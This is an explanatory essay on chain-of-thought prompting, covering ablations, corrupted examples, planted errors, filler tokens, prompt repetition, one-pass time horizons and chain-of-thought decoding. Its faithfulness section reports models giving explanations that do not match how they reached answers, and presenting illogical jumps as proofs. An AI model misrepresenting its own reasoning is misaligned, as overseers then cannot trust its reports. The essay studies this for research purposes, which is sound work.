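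Chain-of-thought prompting improved the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), but their responses took 35% to 600% longer. Among reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse.

The instruction also made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2% when Meincke and colleagues counted only questions that it answered correctly all 25 times. A model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance of meeting that standard, but the chance drops to 60% if the model is right 98% of the time. A few slips in long responses are therefore enough to lower the score sharply, even if average accuracy rises.

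None of this counts against the 2022 finding, because it measures something else. Wei and colleagues compared answers with steps to answers without them. Many newer models write steps whether or not anyone asks, so adding the instruction compares steps with steps. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning on a fraction q of problems by default, and that its accuracy is s with steps and d without. Asking for steps every time then adds only

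$$s - [\,q s + (1 - q)\,d\,] = (1 - q)(s - d)$$

The smaller Qwen model scores 91.1 on GSM8K when it writes out steps and 23.1 when it answers directly, a difference of 68 points. If it already wrote steps on 95% of problems by default, instructing it to do so would add only 3.4 points, because the instruction would affect only the remaining 5%.

Reasoning models may still reason before the visible reply begins, even when asked for a direct answer, so the small gains of o3-mini and o4-mini are weak evidence of how those models would perform without any reasoning. GPQA Diamond also depends more on specialist knowledge than GSM8K does, so a smaller gain is unsurprising even for the other models.

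The effect of written steps is still large in a comparison that actually prevents the model from writing them. Sprague and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as a model that writes steps by default on reasoning problems, so telling it to do so should change little. The 8-billion-parameter version solved 74% of GSM8K problems when it had room to write, but only 14% when Kurtulush limited its answers to 32 tokens.

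## What happens when the text of the reasoning is changed

A model that writes before it answers can turn the question into arithmetic, gets many more forward passes, and surrounds the problem with related text. Any of these might explain the higher scores, so Wei and colleagues wrote three altered versions of their 2022 prompt, each to test one of these explanations.

- **Equation only.** The examples gave an equation and then the answer. If a chain of thought helps only because it produces the equation to solve, this should work equally well.
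- **Dots only.** The examples replaced the working with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. This allows extra forward passes on harder problems but records no results.
- **Reasoning after the answer.** The examples gave the answer first and the full working afterwards. If worked solutions help by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, they should still help in this order.

The table shows the percentage LaMDA (137 billion parameters) got right. MAWPS is a set of mostly easy word problems that includes SingleOp and MultiArith.

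| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters of two words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 50.1 | – |
| Dots only | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

Putting the reasoning after the answer removed the whole benefit on GSM8K and last letters, and nearly all of it on MAWPS. The last-letter result is the most striking because the examples contained the entire method, yet LaMDA got nothing right when it had to answer first. The prompt held the same information in both orders, but LaMDA could use its own written steps to answer only when the reasoning came first. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from those written steps, at least for LaMDA and these prompts.

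The result with dots is weaker evidence, because LaMDA had probably seen little text in which dots replaced written reasoning and so may not have learned to use the extra passes. Some later models do perform better with filler.

The equations recovered about half of the gain on MAWPS but none on GSM8K, so on short problems the steps don't have to be in sentences. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too complicated to turn into an equation in one go. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, confusing minutes with points, which fits their explanation. But that expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. The model got the question wrong because it couldn't do a multiplication and an addition together. With a chain of thought, it worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 first and then reached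 the total of 9.

### Examples with broken logic

Another way to find out what matters is to corrupt the worked examples and let the model write its own steps. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who introduced voting, corrupted all eight arithmetic examples by hand. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The problem is to find how many are left.

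| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Irrelevant reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74 | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah | Patricia's hair must reach 19 + 31 = 50 inches before she cuts it |
| Next step | They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 | They ate 35, so 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 | It is 29 inches now, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21 |
| Answer | 39 | 39 | 21 |

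The invalid version keeps the numbers from the question, the chocolates, the correct answer and an order in which each step continues from the one before, but its logic is wrong. The difference between the sisters' shares does not help find the total, the 35 they ate should be subtracted rather than added, and the 6 has no source.

Here are the scores on 800 GSM8K problems, as percentages:

| Model | Direct | Valid | Invalid | Irrelevant |
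| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues say that examples with invalid reasoning preserve 80 to 90% of the performance, but that figure compares raw scores. With those examples, text-davinci-002 kept 73% of its gain over direct answering (24.1 of 33.1 points), and PaLM, which had no instruction tuning, kept about three-quarters.

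The model's written reasoning is more informative than its scores. After seeing eight nonsensical solutions, text-davinci-002 produced chains that looked much like its usual ones, and when it reached the right answer, the steps were almost always sound. It can't have learned those steps from the examples, which didn't contain them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already acquired the skill in pretraining, and that the examples mostly show it what kind of text to produce, namely several ordered steps about the question. The results with Kojima and colleagues' trigger phrase support the same conclusion, since the model used a sound method of its own when the phrase supplied none, as it did when the altered examples supplied a bad one.

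The examples still affect the model's output. When they contained valid reasoning that belonged to another problem, like the reasoning about Patricia's hair, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no working at all. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the resulting chains and found that 15 had copied the examples by straying from the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Putting the steps in the wrong order also cut the score sharply, to 23.1%.

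"Format" is a slightly misleading word for what the examples convey, because even the invalid ones show that the solver should take numbers from the question, do one operation at a time and carry the result forward. That is a fair part of the method for a school word problem. The drop of 9 points also suggests that valid logic helped text-davinci-002. It helped text-davinci-003 less, and it did not help Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked arithmetic and which did just as well with invalid examples.

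Examples seem to matter less when a model already knows more about the kind of problem. Wang and colleagues suggest using the effect of examples as a rough measure of a model's prior knowledge. I expect block stacking and word problems to give very different results on such a test. In Stechly and colleagues' block-stacking tests, GPT-4 rarely succeeded until it had seen examples of a suitable method, so those examples probably taught it something.

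Critics objected that word problems and a set of factual questions were too few tasks, and too easy, to support a general claim. In response, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* repeated the experiment with Codex on all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using three examples for each. On average, invalid examples did almost as well as valid ones and better than direct answering. However, the gap varied considerably between tasks, and the experiment tested only one model.

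One of its altered examples asks for the value of "not (not not True)". The solution starts with two correct rules, that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or". It then reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, and makes the same mistake again to reach False, which is the correct answer. The paper calls reasoning like this "completely illogical", but a model could still learn a good deal about how to solve the problem from the two rules.

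The project also revealed, by accident, that at least three of the prompts Suzgun and colleagues had published for these tasks already contained errors. In one, −41 changes to −61 without explanation, and the solution then gives −61 × −3 as 123, which is the correct answer for −41 × −3. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed the mistakes, which means that their well-known gains came partly from invalid examples.

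### Errors in the chain itself

A faulty step in the chain the model is writing can have a much larger effect than a faulty example in the prompt, because the step concerns the problem the model has to solve.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They then cut chains short and asked for an immediate answer. They also replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

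The table shows four of the tasks. The middle columns give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points in the chain where the researchers intervened.

| Task | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without → with chain (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
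| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

On ARC Easy, the model could nearly always give the same answer without its chain, so the skill was available in one pass and the written steps were unnecessary. On AQuA, the full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. These results match the division between tasks that gain from written steps and tasks that don't, but LogiQA is an exception. The model's answers there often depended on the chain, yet accuracy barely moved, so the changes must have hurt about as often as they helped.

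Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains, which made little difference, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact phrasing. Replacing the chains with dots gave no improvement over answering directly. On most tasks, larger models depended on their chains less than smaller ones did. Models also depended on them less for easy addition problems than for hard ones. The simplest explanation is that a model needs to write less when it can do more in one pass.

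Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, brought this kind of test up to date with 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2. They gave each model a GSM8K problem and the first few steps of a solution, then asked it to finish. The steps came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so strictly speaking the models were continuing someone else's chain. The researchers altered the steps in five ways, with 100 problems for each:

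| Change to the partial solution | Average loss (points) |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 |
| A switch of units, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 |
| A claim that the problem's author believes a false equation | 2.8 |
| Missing steps, followed by a request for the answer | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | 0.4 |

The average for wrong calculations hides an enormous range:

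| Model | Correct steps (%) | With a wrong calculation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The two smallest models lost 58 and 56 points. GPT-4o-mini's failures show how this happens. In one problem, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half away. The altered solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, and the model correctly halved 54 and answered 27. Gemini 3 Flash, given a solution that put 40 − 7 at 89, called this a typo, used 33 and got the right answer. Mistral Large redid the same calculation without mentioning the error.

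Aravindan and Kejriwal find that resistance to wrong calculations rises steeply with model size. Their regression relies on guessed sizes for several models whose companies don't publish parameter counts, but the trend is clear enough from the models with known sizes.

The other results are harder to interpret. Part of the loss from switching minutes to seconds may come from the marking, because the quantity is still correct and many of the questions don't say which unit they want. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's own example of missing steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the steps out. The test therefore doesn't measure what a model can do in one pass, and the small loss doesn't support their view that large models can bridge the gap internally.

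The large models' success with wrong calculations is just as hard to interpret. A model that answers correctly despite a planted error may have ignored the text, but Gemini clearly read it closely and corrected the error. Cutting the chain short, as Lanham and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity because the model can't write further steps to correct anything.

### Why broken examples do so little harm and broken steps so much

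Eight nonsensical example solutions had little effect on text-davinci-002, while a single wrong sum in the chain often made Gemma 3 4B fail. These results are compatible because the first experiment changed the examples to test where the method came from, and the second changed the chain to test whether the answer depends on what the chain says.

In the cafeteria problem, for instance, no step uses the result of the worked example about Leah, so the calculation needed is the same even if that example wrongly adds 35 instead of subtracting it. But a model that relies on its own chain will add the 6 new apples to whatever number the chain gives for 23 − 20, so an error there carries through to the answer.

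Taken together, the results suggest that, at least on arithmetic, the model had the skill before it saw the prompt and uses it through the text it writes. The invalid-example studies show only that the logic of *the examples* matters little, since the chains that led to correct answers were nearly all valid. They don't prove that the content of reasoning is irrelevant, though people sometimes cite them that way. Because the combined evidence comes from different models, it would be more convincing to give one model invalid examples and then plant errors in the chains it produces.

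### Right answers, wrong explanations

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. This is separate from whether the chain helps. Writing "23 − 20 = 3" may improve the answer because the model later reads the 3, even if the network found the 3 in a way unrelated to how people subtract.

Early studies of faithfulness usually planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether the model reported using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two swapped, so the correct answer was Yes to one version and No to the other.

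Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No 99% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one chain of thought, it explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No 63% of the time, and in one chain it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. An evaluator who had asked only the second question might have concluded that the model couldn't compare the two locations, although it had stated the relevant facts when answering the first.

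Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured Yes or No across that group of questions, and its errors went in the favoured direction. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

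The test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, so these figures don't mean that Claude's chains are 99.96% faithful. A model could answer both questions correctly and still describe its reasoning wrongly. The figures also don't prove that the models decided first and made up reasons afterwards. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, but they also found signs of the lean towards Yes or No in the models' internal activations before any reasoning began.

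The reasoning models' low rates agree with a study described in *Lie to Me* (2026). That study found reasoning models much more faithful than others, but it tested only one kind of hint on MMLU. Reasoning models can still be unfaithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many further cases in a reasoning model without planted hints, including chains that leave out an important part of the decision.

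Arcuschin and colleagues also found models solving hard mathematics problems by jumping illogically to the correct result and presenting it as proved. If the written argument doesn't support a correct answer, the answer is poor evidence that the model can do the reasoning, since the model may have guessed or remembered it.

### Are the steps only mumbling?

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the block-stacking experiments, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. He compares the text that reasoning models produce to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words may help but their meaning is largely irrelevant. He thinks the models do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval", and that the extra text makes it easier to retrieve a good answer. In a 2026 position paper, his group asks researchers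 to stop describing this text as reasoning or thinking.

Their main evidence is an experiment from 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. Even when trained only on correct reasoning, the model sometimes reached a right solution through invalid steps. The magazine also describes a study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern and Berkeley, in which 30 to 60% of the steps had hardly any effect on the answers to math questions.

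I think Kambhampati is right that nobody should treat a chain as a record of what happened inside the network. But the claim that the chain's meaning is incidental is much harder to accept as a general rule. If it were true of arithmetic, changing 56 buttons to 54 should not have changed the answer from 28 to 27. In the Northeastern and Berkeley result, 40 to 70% of the steps also had more than a minimal effect. A reasoning model may well write a lot of padding around a few results that its answer depends on.

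Even if Kambhampati is right about retrieval, a model that has to write before it can retrieve a solution still has a skill that depends on written steps. The theory matters more for predicting where that skill will fail, because a general procedure should still work on problems unlike anything in the training data, but retrieval should not.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this line of criticism. He told the magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that an earlier critique by researchers at Apple relied on a quirk of models that are now obsolete. As proof he pointed to the chain of thought behind the solution to a famous open geometry problem, which he said anyone could read. But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model. Readers can check the mathematics in the summary, but they can't change a step in the original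 chain and see whether the model still reaches the proof.

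## How much models can do with no written steps

To measure how much written steps help a model, researchers have to compare its scores with and without them. Planting an error in a chain of thought shows whether the model used the chain, but not how well it would have done without one. If a model already answers 90% of questions correctly without written steps, adding them can raise its score by at most 10 percentage points.

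### Measuring direct answers in minutes

A single benchmark can't track direct answering over many years, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones may pass nearly all of them. Some researchers instead estimate a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to complete tasks that a model gets right half the time. This time is a measure of task difficulty, and the model itself may answer in a second.

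To find the horizon, researchers record how long each question takes people and how often the model gets it right. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the tasks get longer:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. The horizon h is the value of t at which P is one half. With h = 3 and k = 1, a model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

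In *Think Fast*, Redwood Research and several partner groups measured the time horizons of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used 43 benchmarks on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, with prompts and output restrictions that stopped the models from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 373 days.

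The human times are a weak point. The researchers had real timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but for the rest they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. As a check, they also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens the reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts. GPT-5.5 could directly answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini around 1,500 tokens. This token horizon doubled every 437 days, which is roughly the same rate of progress as they found using human times.

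METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Redwood Research attributes the difference to most progress since GPT-4 having come from written reasoning. That is plausible, but the 95% interval for the 373-day estimate runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's figure, and the two studies used different tasks. Redwood's explanation is supported by the fact that even the fastest-improving subject in *Think Fast* had a doubling time of 246 days, longer than METR's figure.

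These doubling times can also change quickly as new models come out. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months.

### When the test becomes too easy

In September 2026 some of the same researchers ran most of the *Think Fast* benchmarks on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks they used. Fitting the curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours. This estimate has no useful upper limit because the suite had too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail.

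The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, whose tasks would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon dropped to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the real benchmarks that Astra had mastered, it was 9 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, already well above the 7 minutes that *Think Fast* had predicted for 2028.

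The number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, although it is reasonable to assume that Astra can't do a 32-hour task without writing anything down. With one two-hour benchmark instead of ten increasingly long ones, the median estimate is 1.1 hours. The fitted curve is also so shallow that a small change in the data can move its halfway point a long way. Even with all ten imaginary benchmarks, k is 0.55, which implies that Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and 22% of tasks that take three hours.

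The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret. These are percentages of correct answers, with no written reasoning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM1k (new word problems in the style of GSM8K) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring the rule behind a grid pattern) | 28 | 92 |
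| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3 | 15 |

Part of the improvement may come from the prompt. The researchers told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and found that this helped, but they hadn't given GPT-5.5 that instruction. This difference seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 28% to 92%. Astra also had a perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups, even though problems in which each step depends on the last should be hardest for a network with a fixed number of layers.

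### Teaching a network to use dots

Filler tokens, such as dots, can improve a model's direct answers, although they add no depth to the computation. In early tests, dots didn't help LaMDA, and filler didn't help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can at least learn to use dots. In their main task, the transformer gets a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

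The researchers trained small networks on two kinds of solution, one containing the sum of every pair of numbers and the other containing dots in place of those sums. A network can solve the problem with dots because the sums don't depend on one another. At one dot it can add 73 and 27 to get 90 (again without carrying), and in the next layer it can check whether the list contains the 10 that would complete the set. It can do this for all the other pairs at the same time.

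On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the networks scored 100% with dots before the answer. Networks that answered directly scored 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. The networks learned to use dots only when their training also included the written sums. Training on dots alone didn't teach them to do this, and training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones failed in eight of nine runs.

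In most published written reasoning, each step depends on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected that adding whole numbers would be too simple for filler to help a large model.

### Gains without special training

Arithmetic is one of the tasks on which later models do gain. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models on 1,000 nested sums, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2 but with five to seven operations, and on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. (The % sign means the remainder after division.) Each prompt included ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before the answer, both in the examples and in the question itself. Here are some of the results, as percentages correct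 without and with filler:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

Counting to 100 provides no information about the sum, yet it raised Opus 4.5's score by about 10 points on both tasks. Several other models gained on only one task or on neither.

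As a control in a larger experiment, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, added filler in the form of full stops to questions for seven older models, including DeepSeek V3, and found no improvement in accuracy. But Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

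These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments used different questions and prompts. Leviathan and colleagues used mostly standard benchmarks, gave no examples containing filler, and told the models that the full stops were irrelevant and should be ignored. Brauer and colleagues chose questions with a clear intermediate value, such as Mozart's age, and gave the model five examples that included filler.

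Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with 17 types of filler, including random numbers, digits of pi and animal names. The results suggest that whether filler helps depends heavily on whether the prompt includes examples. Several types that lowered accuracy with no examples were among the most helpful with ten, while counting to 100 helped with no examples but not with ten. A null result with one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler.

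The effect of counting tokens also depends on the task. Brauer and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt's earlier finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. For Astra, 500 counting tokens added 12 points on competition mathematics and about 4 on GPQA Diamond, but ten tokens lowered its score by 14 points on one set of numerical strategy questions.

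### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues examined two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by converting the internal values at each filler position into the token they most resembled. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, a model has to recall 74 and 6 and then sum them. The first number tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got such a question wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the difficulty lay in combining them.

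The researchers tested whether the model used these values by taking two questions that added the same number to different facts and copying the internal values at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The model then answered the second question with the first question's answer about 13% of the time. More often, the first question's answer only moved up the model's ranking, typically from about 96th to 11th.

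The same method shows how filler differs from a chain of thought. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps on the equations, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order as the network's layers produce them when it answers directly, but spread over more positions. This is further evidence that a model's success with filler reflects what it can do in one pass.

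Filler doesn't always help by giving the model extra positions at which to calculate, though. With no examples in the prompt, filler made of counting raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question or anything else before them, the score was still 60.7%. The model can't have worked on the problem at positions with no access to it, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention was spread across the prompt.

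### Asking the question twice

Repeating the question is a simpler method with a clearer explanation. Each position in a transformer can receive information only from earlier positions, so if the answer options come before the question, the network processes them without any information from the question. When the whole prompt appears a second time, the network can use the question as it processes the options again.

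Leviathan and colleagues tested prompt repetition on seven models told not to reason. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly worsened them in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only a handful of improvements. The largest gains came on tasks they designed to show the effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, was right 21% of the time when the prompt appeared once and 97% when it appeared twice.

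Repetition doesn't help every model. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which tests models on mathematics and reading questions in 43 languages, finds that repetition improves a GPT model's direct answers but not a Claude Haiku model's.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the question in the prompt made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 tests, and five of those were improvements. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. A small part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from rereading the question, and a direct prompt can provide that part just as well by including the question twice.

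### Memorized answers and hidden reasoning

A high direct score can overstate how much a model works out in one pass. Some of the *Think Fast* questions test factual recall, as Redwood Research acknowledge. A person might take a long time to reconstruct a formula that a model has memorized, and the question would then count as a long task that the model had solved. Astra answered 89% of the GPQA Diamond questions, and the curve fitted to that benchmark put its horizon beyond the longest task in the suite. This is probably because human time is a poor measure of difficulty when a question depends on specialist knowledge, so the result doesn't show that Astra can do days of scientific reasoning in one pass.

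Memorization is a much weaker explanation for the nested sums. Baherwani and colleagues drew the numbers at random from −99 to 99, so the six numbers in a five-operation sum allow about 60 trillion combinations, before counting the choice of operations. Memorization also can't easily explain the gains from filler, because the same 1,000 problems appeared with and without it.

A model may also write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to produce the counting tokens itself, about 90% of its responses contained explicit reasoning. They discarded those responses, but the model tends to reason on harder problems, so the remaining problems were easier than average. Filler appears to raise Opus 4.6's score on nested arithmetic from 61.7% to 91.7%, but much of that gain may come from this selection. For Opus 4.5, they could prevent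 explicit reasoning by writing the start of the answer themselves. That lowered its score with filler from 67% to 57%, which is the figure in the table.

Researchers can't write the start of an OpenAI model's answer for it, so they had to rely on settings that turn reasoning off or keep it low. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested sums and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. Such a large improvement could mean that GPT-5.5 was still using a hidden chain of thought, but in that case it should have scored more than 3% on logic puzzles and KenKen.

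### A one-pass skill that a prompt can hide

Qwen3.5-397B is the clearest case of a hidden one-pass skill. It got none of the four-digit multiplications right when the prompt contained no examples, and 90.6% right with ten. Ten examples can hardly teach a network to multiply four-digit numbers, so the model could evidently already do it in direct answers. It didn't show this with the first prompt, probably because that prompt didn't establish the form of the answer. Baherwani and colleagues instead describe the zero as a case where the model "cannot solve the task". Unsuitable filler could also hide the skill. With animal names before the answer, the model rambled at length and its score fell back to zero.

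Most of the gains from better direct prompts are far smaller than those from written steps. Filler added about 10 points to Opus 4.5's arithmetic scores, whereas a chain of thought added 39 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K. Baherwani and colleagues also note that filler helps much less than written steps on the same problems. These methods give little reason to think that the 2022 models could have solved most of GSM8K's word problems without written steps, though someone may yet find a direct prompt that works much better.

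Newer models can solve most GSM1k word problems without written steps. GPT-5.5 answers 84% correctly and Astra 97%, so on problems of this kind, written steps can add at most 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Astra.

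## Finding step-by-step reasoning without asking for it

A prompt may supply part of the skill it is meant to reveal. Even "Let's think step by step" implies that the problem has steps. Wang and Zhou (2024) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* that a prompt may break a task into parts, get the model to write more tokens, or show it the exact procedure, and that these effects are hard to separate.

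Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce a chain of thought without changing the question or the model's weights. Some change how the software chooses tokens, and others edit the model's internal activations. If a correct chain appears without a request for steps, the skill can't have come from the request.

### Starting with a different word

Wang and Zhou gave base models a bare question in the format "Q: [question] A:" so that the models would answer the question instead of continuing it. With greedy decoding, the models often answered immediately. The researchers then took the ten most probable *first* tokens, including the greedy one, and continued greedily from each to get ten different responses, a method they call chain-of-thought decoding.

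In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of the price. The answer is $64 (eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3). Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00" with greedy decoding, and responses beginning "60", "Kylar" and "If" also gave 60. The tenth response, which began "We can calculate", subtracted a $16 discount from the full price of $80 to get 64.

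A vote among these responses would have chosen the wrong answer. But Wang and Zhou noticed that models were usually more certain of an answer when they had written steps first, so they chose the response with the largest margin:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{t \in A_k}\left[\,p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t})\,\right]$$

Here Aₖ is the set of tokens in the final answer of response k, and x¹ and x² are the most probable and second most probable tokens at each of those positions. Suppose "64" takes two tokens. If the top two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01 for the first token and 0.96 and 0.02 for the second, the margins are 0.97 and 0.94, and Δ is their average, 0.955. In the glasses problem, Δ was 0.994 for the response with steps and 0.029 for the greedy one.

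The rule doesn't require the correct answer. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the responses it picked contained a chain of thought, and PaLM-2 Large's accuracy rose from 44% to 72%. Picking the response with the highest overall probability gave only 37%, or 51% after adjusting for length.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with greedy decoding and then with chain-of-thought decoding. The year task asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year.

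| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | Even or odd year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 9.9 → 25.1 | 14.3 → 45.7 | 35.0 → 66.0 |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 31.2 → 38.2 | 37.8 → 66.5 | 62.2 → 73.5 |
| PaLM-2 Large (base) | 34.8 → 63.2 | – | 57.0 → 95.0 |

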